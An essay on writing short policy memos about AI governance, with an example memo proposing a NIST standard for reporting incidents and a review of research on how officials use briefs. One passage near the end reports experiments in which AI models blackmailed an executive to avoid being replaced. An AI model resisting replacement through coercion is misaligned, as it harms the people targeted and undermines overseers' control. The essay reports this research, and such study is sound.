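> Subject: One report for serious AI incidents
>
> The Senator should ask the committee to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write a standard for reporting serious AI incidents, so that one report can satisfy both California and New York. California gives AI developers 15 days to report to its Office of Emergency Services. From January 1, New York will give them 72 hours to report the same incident to its Department of Financial Services. Both states may accept equivalent federal guidance instead, and NIST can write it under its existing authority to develop voluntary AI standards. The states would still enforce their own laws. We suggest this language for the report on the fiscal 2028 Commerce Department spending bill: "The Committee directs NIST to publish, within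 180 days, a voluntary standard for reporting critical AI safety incidents within 72 hours, and to consult California and New York on accepting it." The work would take four staff one year and cost about $1 million. We are not asking for new money. Developers may object that they can already send both states the same report within 72 hours. That is true, but Illinois has a related law and other states may follow, and a federal standard would give them a common rule to adopt. The appendix compares the laws line by line.

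The objection in the memo came up when the researcher compared the two laws. It's also the one a company lobbyist is most likely to raise with the aide, who will now have an answer ready. A weaker objection, such as cost, would have been easier to dismiss but less useful to include.

The appendix holds details the aide will need only if interested. It would list the section numbers of each law, explain the 24-hour rule for immediate danger, which the federal standard would have to keep, and say when the reporting period starts. In California it starts when an incident is discovered, while in New York it's enough for the developer to learn facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

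The memo leaves out a related problem, that neither state has to share its reports with the federal government. Solving it would require a federal office to receive the reports, with its own budget and confidentiality rules, so that request belongs in another memo.

The proposal's main weakness is that Congress can't make California or New York accept the standard. The Harvard Kennedy School warns in its advice on policy writing that a memo is sometimes the wrong tool. Before sending this one, the writer should phone both state offices and ask what they would need to see in a federal document to accept it. The request to the senator is pointless if either office doesn't intend to accept one.

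### Changing the request for other readers

A committee staffer who works on the spending bill probably knows what NIST does and may have seen similar requests, so the memo can drop most of the background and begin with the proposed language. It should say which senators have asked for that language and whether NIST has objected. The request changes for a staffer on a committee handling a new version of the FRONTIER Act. If that bill replaces the state reporting rules, NIST will have no mismatch left to fix, so the writer might instead ask the committee to keep the four items that companies already report.

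An official at NIST can't add anything to a committee report, so the request becomes "NIST should publish a draft incident-reporting standard for public comment by June." The memo would cite the statute that gives NIST the power, name the team that could do the work, and attach a draft form. The Harvard Kennedy School recommends framing a proposal around what an agency is already trying to do, so the writer would look for a current NIST project that the standard could join. The official will also want to know what other work this would displace.

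For a British civil servant, the useful part of the finding is that large AI companies will soon have to prepare the same four items for two American states. The memo can leave out which office in New York receives the report. If ministers are considering a reporting scheme, the request might be: "Advise the minister to ask for the report that companies already write for California and New York, with a copy to the AI Security Institute," the government body that tests advanced models. The writer would replace the American law with a short comparison of options for the submission to the minister, including doing nothing, a voluntary agreement with companies, and legislation. The memo would also give costs in pounds and name the other departments the official has to consult before anything reaches the minister.

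## Whether short memos work and what they leave out

Nobody appears to have given some officials a one-page memo, given others the ten-page version, and recorded what each group did. The closest evidence is five randomised trials of short documents and emails. They measured different outcomes, and only one varied length.

### What the trials measured

*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which researchers emailed 6,509 US state legislators a link to a one-page brief on child abuse and its effects on mental health. They measured whether legislators opened the emails and clicked on the brief. Some legislators got national figures, some got figures for their own state, and some got state figures plus an estimate of what abuse cost the state's public services. In the group that got cost estimates,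 22.8 percent opened the first email, compared with 18.5 percent of those who got national figures and 14.8 percent of those who got state figures alone. But the researchers had assigned whole states to each version, and the differences were no longer statistically significant once they allowed for that. The cost estimates also didn't make legislators more likely to click on the brief.

In *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*, Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012) measured readers' beliefs and asked what they did afterwards. They invited more than 75,000 people, mostly from international development mailing lists, and 807 signed up. About 60 percent of those worked for aid organisations or charities, so few were officials. Three groups received a three-page brief on whether farming programmes, such as home gardens, improve children's nutrition. Two of these groups also received an opinion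 piece, credited to a named expert for one group and to an unnamed researcher for the other. A fourth group received a brief on another subject.

The nutrition brief raised the share of people with an opinion about the strength of the evidence by 11 to 27 percentage points, depending on the programme, but did not significantly change the average rating of that evidence. Most readers who had thought the evidence was strong still thought so, even though the brief challenged that view, and they tended to rate the brief highly. The opinion piece made the document longer but had no measurable effect on beliefs. Half the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up, so these modest results are uncertain.

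Of the 141 readers who had planned to tell someone about the message, 84 said a week later that they had. An aide who likes a memo also has to pass its message on.

Two trials from Pennsylvania State University measured what legislators did in public. For *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) sent 3,034 state legislators on health committees up to 75 emails each over about a year, with links to fact sheets of one or two pages. Another 1,016 legislators got no emails. The first group wrote 24 percent more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. But posts don't show how legislators voted, and comparing emails with no emails can't show whether brevity helped.

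In the other trial, *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues worked with 96 congressional offices on child and family policy. They asked some offices what evidence they needed and arranged meetings with suitable researchers, while the rest received publicly available research materials. About 23 percent more of the offices in the first group introduced bills that mentioned research. The count included bills that merely called for a study, so it doesn't show that the bills were better. Still, the result suggests that taking a memo to a meeting works better than only emailing it.

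The trial that varied length tested survey invitations, not policy memos. Rogers and Lasky-Fink (2020), in *Write shorter messages*, emailed 7,002 leaders of US school districts asking them to fill in a survey. Half received a 127-word email, and the rest received a 49-word version with five sentences cut. The survey link was clicked by 2.7 percent of those sent the longer email and 4.8 percent of those sent the shorter one. When the researchers asked 148 other people to guess which version did better, two-thirds picked the longer one. The result is a good reason to keep the covering email short, but it doesn't show whether a one-page memo works better than a four-page one. Both emails would fit in the top third of a page, and clicking on a link is a much smaller commitment than sponsoring an amendment.

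### How Congress uses science

Even a memo that an aide reads closely may not change the office's position. For *Science communication in Congress* (2023), Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues interviewed 58 congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year in Congress on fellowships. They distinguished "strategic" use of science, which supports a position the office already holds, from "substantive" use, which helps the office reach one.

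Staff used science strategically 73 percent of the time and substantively 19 percent, according to Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, which summarizes the study for animal advocates. The figures for fellows were 68 and 18 percent. Research on congressional committees in the 1980s had put substantive use at about 17 percent.

*Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (2024) reports that fellows had far less trouble than other staff with finding and understanding research. The researchers had expected fellows to use more of it to form positions, but they didn't. If scientific training doesn't change how an office uses evidence, a shorter and clearer document probably won't either.

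The easiest reader to help is a staffer whose boss already agrees with the memo. A senator who favours testing AI models before the military buys them can use a statistic and a draft clause straight away. This is useful because many sympathetic legislators have no text to propose, but it doesn't show that the evidence persuaded anyone.

Staff need more help on issues where their office has no position. On those issues, 94 percent said they lacked time, compared with 67 percent on issues where the office had a position. They also had more trouble finding information and knowing whom to call, and they more often found the material badly presented. A clear one-page memo with a phone number addresses all of these problems.

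*Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress*, a letter about the research in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests looking for new technical subjects on which the parties have not yet taken sides. They probably haven't yet taken sides on what an AI incident report should contain, but they probably have on whether federal law should override state AI laws. The interviews, held between 2017 and 2019, covered some of the most polarised subjects in Congress, so offices may be more open to evidence on some AI questions than these figures imply.

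### What a short memo leaves out

Doubts are easy to cut from a memo because they take up space and weaken the request. Edward Tufte, a statistician known for criticising slide presentations, studied a case in which a buried doubt may have contributed to seven deaths. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and Boeing engineers prepared slides for NASA on how dangerous the damage was. One slide's title referred to "conservatism" in the test data, which sounded reassuring. Near the bottom, under several levels of bullet points, the engineers noted that the foam was far outside the range of the tests, with 640 times the volume of the test pieces by their own figures.

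Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth. The board that investigated the accident included Tufte's analysis in its report and agreed that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk.

The case applies only partly to memos. The engineers included the caveat but put it where a hurried reader would miss it, on a slide that was crowded rather than short. Tufte wanted NASA to use written technical reports instead of slides, and a memo in full sentences goes some way towards that. The board also blamed much more than the slides, including managers who had not pursued requests for pictures of the wing. But an overconfident heading is a danger in memos too, because it will mislead a skimmer who reads nothing else.

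The best remedy is to state the doubt right beside the claim. In the invented memo about leaky AI models, the second sentence could end with an eight-word caveat: "Six of the ten models we tested leaked confidential instructions, though we tried only one kind of attack."

Spreading the caveats through the document works less well. The brief in the trial by Beynon and colleagues said at several points that the evidence was inconclusive. Some readers still concluded that breeding crops to contain more nutrients was a proven solution, perhaps because the message was complicated or because they had barely read the brief.

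A memo with one request also leaves out the alternatives. In a well-known dispute, such as liability for AI companies, legislators will hear the other side anyway, for instance from a lobbyist. But AI policy has many obscure technical questions on which only one group has written anything. On those, the writer should name the most plausible alternative and say why they rejected it, which takes a sentence or two. A writer who has no firm preference should send a policy brief instead.

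The next complaint is that an aide can't defend a position without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose the aide recommends the testing requirement, and the legislative director asks why the developers can't test their own models. If the memo doesn't answer that question, the aide has to guess or drop the idea. Close to 60 percent of the staff in the study of Congress said they had difficulty explaining science to people outside the office, and many of them will therefore not want to improvise an answer.

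Memo writers usually make up for what they leave out by linking to the full research. Links are easy to add and every memo should have them, but most people don't follow them, even when they mean to. In the nutrition trial, 99 people still taking part after a week had said they would read the full report behind the brief, but only 26 of them had done so. These people had volunteered for a study about research, so a congressional aide is unlikely to be more diligent. The memo should therefore answer obvious objections in its main text rather than in an appendix.

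A few more sentences can reduce all these problems. It is harder to answer the complaint that demanding ready-made requests favours small, familiar measures. Policymakers often treat far-reaching policies as outside the range the public would accept, according to the Evidence & Policy blog's *Breaking the Overton Window* (2024). It is easy to write a short memo asking for a voluntary reporting standard that costs $1 million. It is much harder to address on one page whether governments should limit the training of the most powerful AI models, because the writer would have to settle how to define those models, check compliance and deal with other countries. If every researcher looks for something an aide can use this month, few will work on that question.

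One reply is that many small measures are still worth having. The essay *Best practices already exist* argues that AI policy lacks political will more than ideas. It notes that no law requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and that even Anthropic scored only 35 percent in one set of 2024 ratings of how AI companies manage risk. Small steps such as incident reporting would also give governments information they need before attempting anything larger.

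A writer can also ask for a first step towards a large measure, such as a hearing on limits on AI training. This puts the subject on an agenda, but somebody still has to do the long research before the hearing, and a norm that rewards only short requests gives them little reason to do it.

Defenders of short memos also answer all four complaints by pointing out that a paper nobody opens conveys no nuance. This justifies making the first document short, but not writing only that document.

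### Long documents that reached officials

Officials sometimes read long documents. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, runs to dozens of pages, and Vice President JD Vance read it. It describes, month by month, American and Chinese companies racing to build AI that surpasses humans, and it has two endings. In one, humanity loses control and dies out. Much of the work went into the forecasts behind the story, which are on separate pages for anyone who wants to check them.

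That arrangement resembles a memo with an appendix, but the main text is as long as a novella. People kept reading because it was a story, and a comparison of reporting deadlines would not hold their attention for that long. Its success is also an exception, since officials never opened a great many other long reports on AI.

It is harder to say what the scenario achieved. It contains no specific request to a particular official, and its authors said that the happier ending was not their policy recommendation. It is impressive that Vance read it, but that doesn't show that the administration changed what it did. A long document can evidently make a senior official think about a subject, but someone still has to follow up with a request, and a short memo is well suited to that.

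Research papers can also reach officials through other people. *Best practices already exist* describes presentations to policymakers, most of which used the "agentic misalignment" paper. In that paper's experiments, which Anthropic published in 2025, AI models in a simulated company blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The presentations relied on the paper, even if few of the officials read it.

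### Researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the shortage of advocates is a much bigger problem than the format. In 2025 he estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He argued that research several steps removed from a decision does little good unless many people are working on the steps in between.

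He also doubted that recommendations on a think tank's website reach anyone in government. He suggested that researchers ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month and whether any had promised to do something. In his own meetings, offices seemed to lack basic facts more than nuance. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

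The estimate is rough. Green-Lowe counted job titles on websites and LinkedIn, made quick judgements about who worked on AI governance, and did not publish the list. He left out the ten people at his own organisation because he expected it to run out of money. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1. He also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which forecasts AI progress. Counting them as researchers would have raised the ratio to about 4. Either change would still leave several researchers per advocate.

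Some researchers also brief officials themselves. Green-Lowe allowed for this by assuming that every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional advocate. That still left nearly three researchers for every advocate.

A more basic objection is that measuring the ratio doesn't show what it should be. Dozens of advocates can use the same paper for years, unlike a surveyor's plan, which is useful on only one site. Good research also wins over respected scientists, whose support can influence officials more than another lobbyist's. And advocates who campaign before the research is done may push for a bad law. Green-Lowe accepted much of the point about credibility, but thought that even a mediocre policy would usually be better than none. People who worry about badly designed regulation will disagree with him, and counting job titles can't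 resolve that disagreement.

His argument implies that length is only part of the problem, since cutting a paper from forty pages to one accomplishes nothing if nobody sends the page to an aide.

### AI summaries

Congressional aides already use chatbots to condense reports, and British civil servants have similar tools. In a government trial in late 2024, about 20,000 of them used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. Whether such tools can replace the author's own summary depends on what they leave out.

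In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the researchers had. In a direct comparison, the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such generalisations. Newer models may well do better, but this is the loss of caveats that critics of short memos worry about, and the original author never sees the AI summary.

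Several people have summarised the study of science in Congress, and their versions show that a summary can mislead whether a person or a language model writes it. Faunalytics had a language model draft its summary and a librarian edit it. The summary keeps the caveat that the study covered unusually polarised subjects, but its title is blunter than the findings, since most staff also said that they used science to develop or amend legislation. Fancy Comma's *Comparing Scientists’ and Non-Scientists’ Use of Science in Congress* (2024), a recap of a talk by Akerlof, gives a 70 to 30 split between strategic and substantive use, which makes substantive use look more common than the 19 percent that Faunalytics reports.

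Authors can make a good summary more likely by putting the request, the main finding and the main doubt in the paper's first paragraph, in words that still make sense when copied elsewhere. A chatbot also makes the appendix more useful. For example, if a director asks how many kinds of attack the researchers tried, an aide can ask the chatbot and check the answer against the page it came from. But the aide has to care enough to ask, and has little reason to care about a paper that arrives without a memo.
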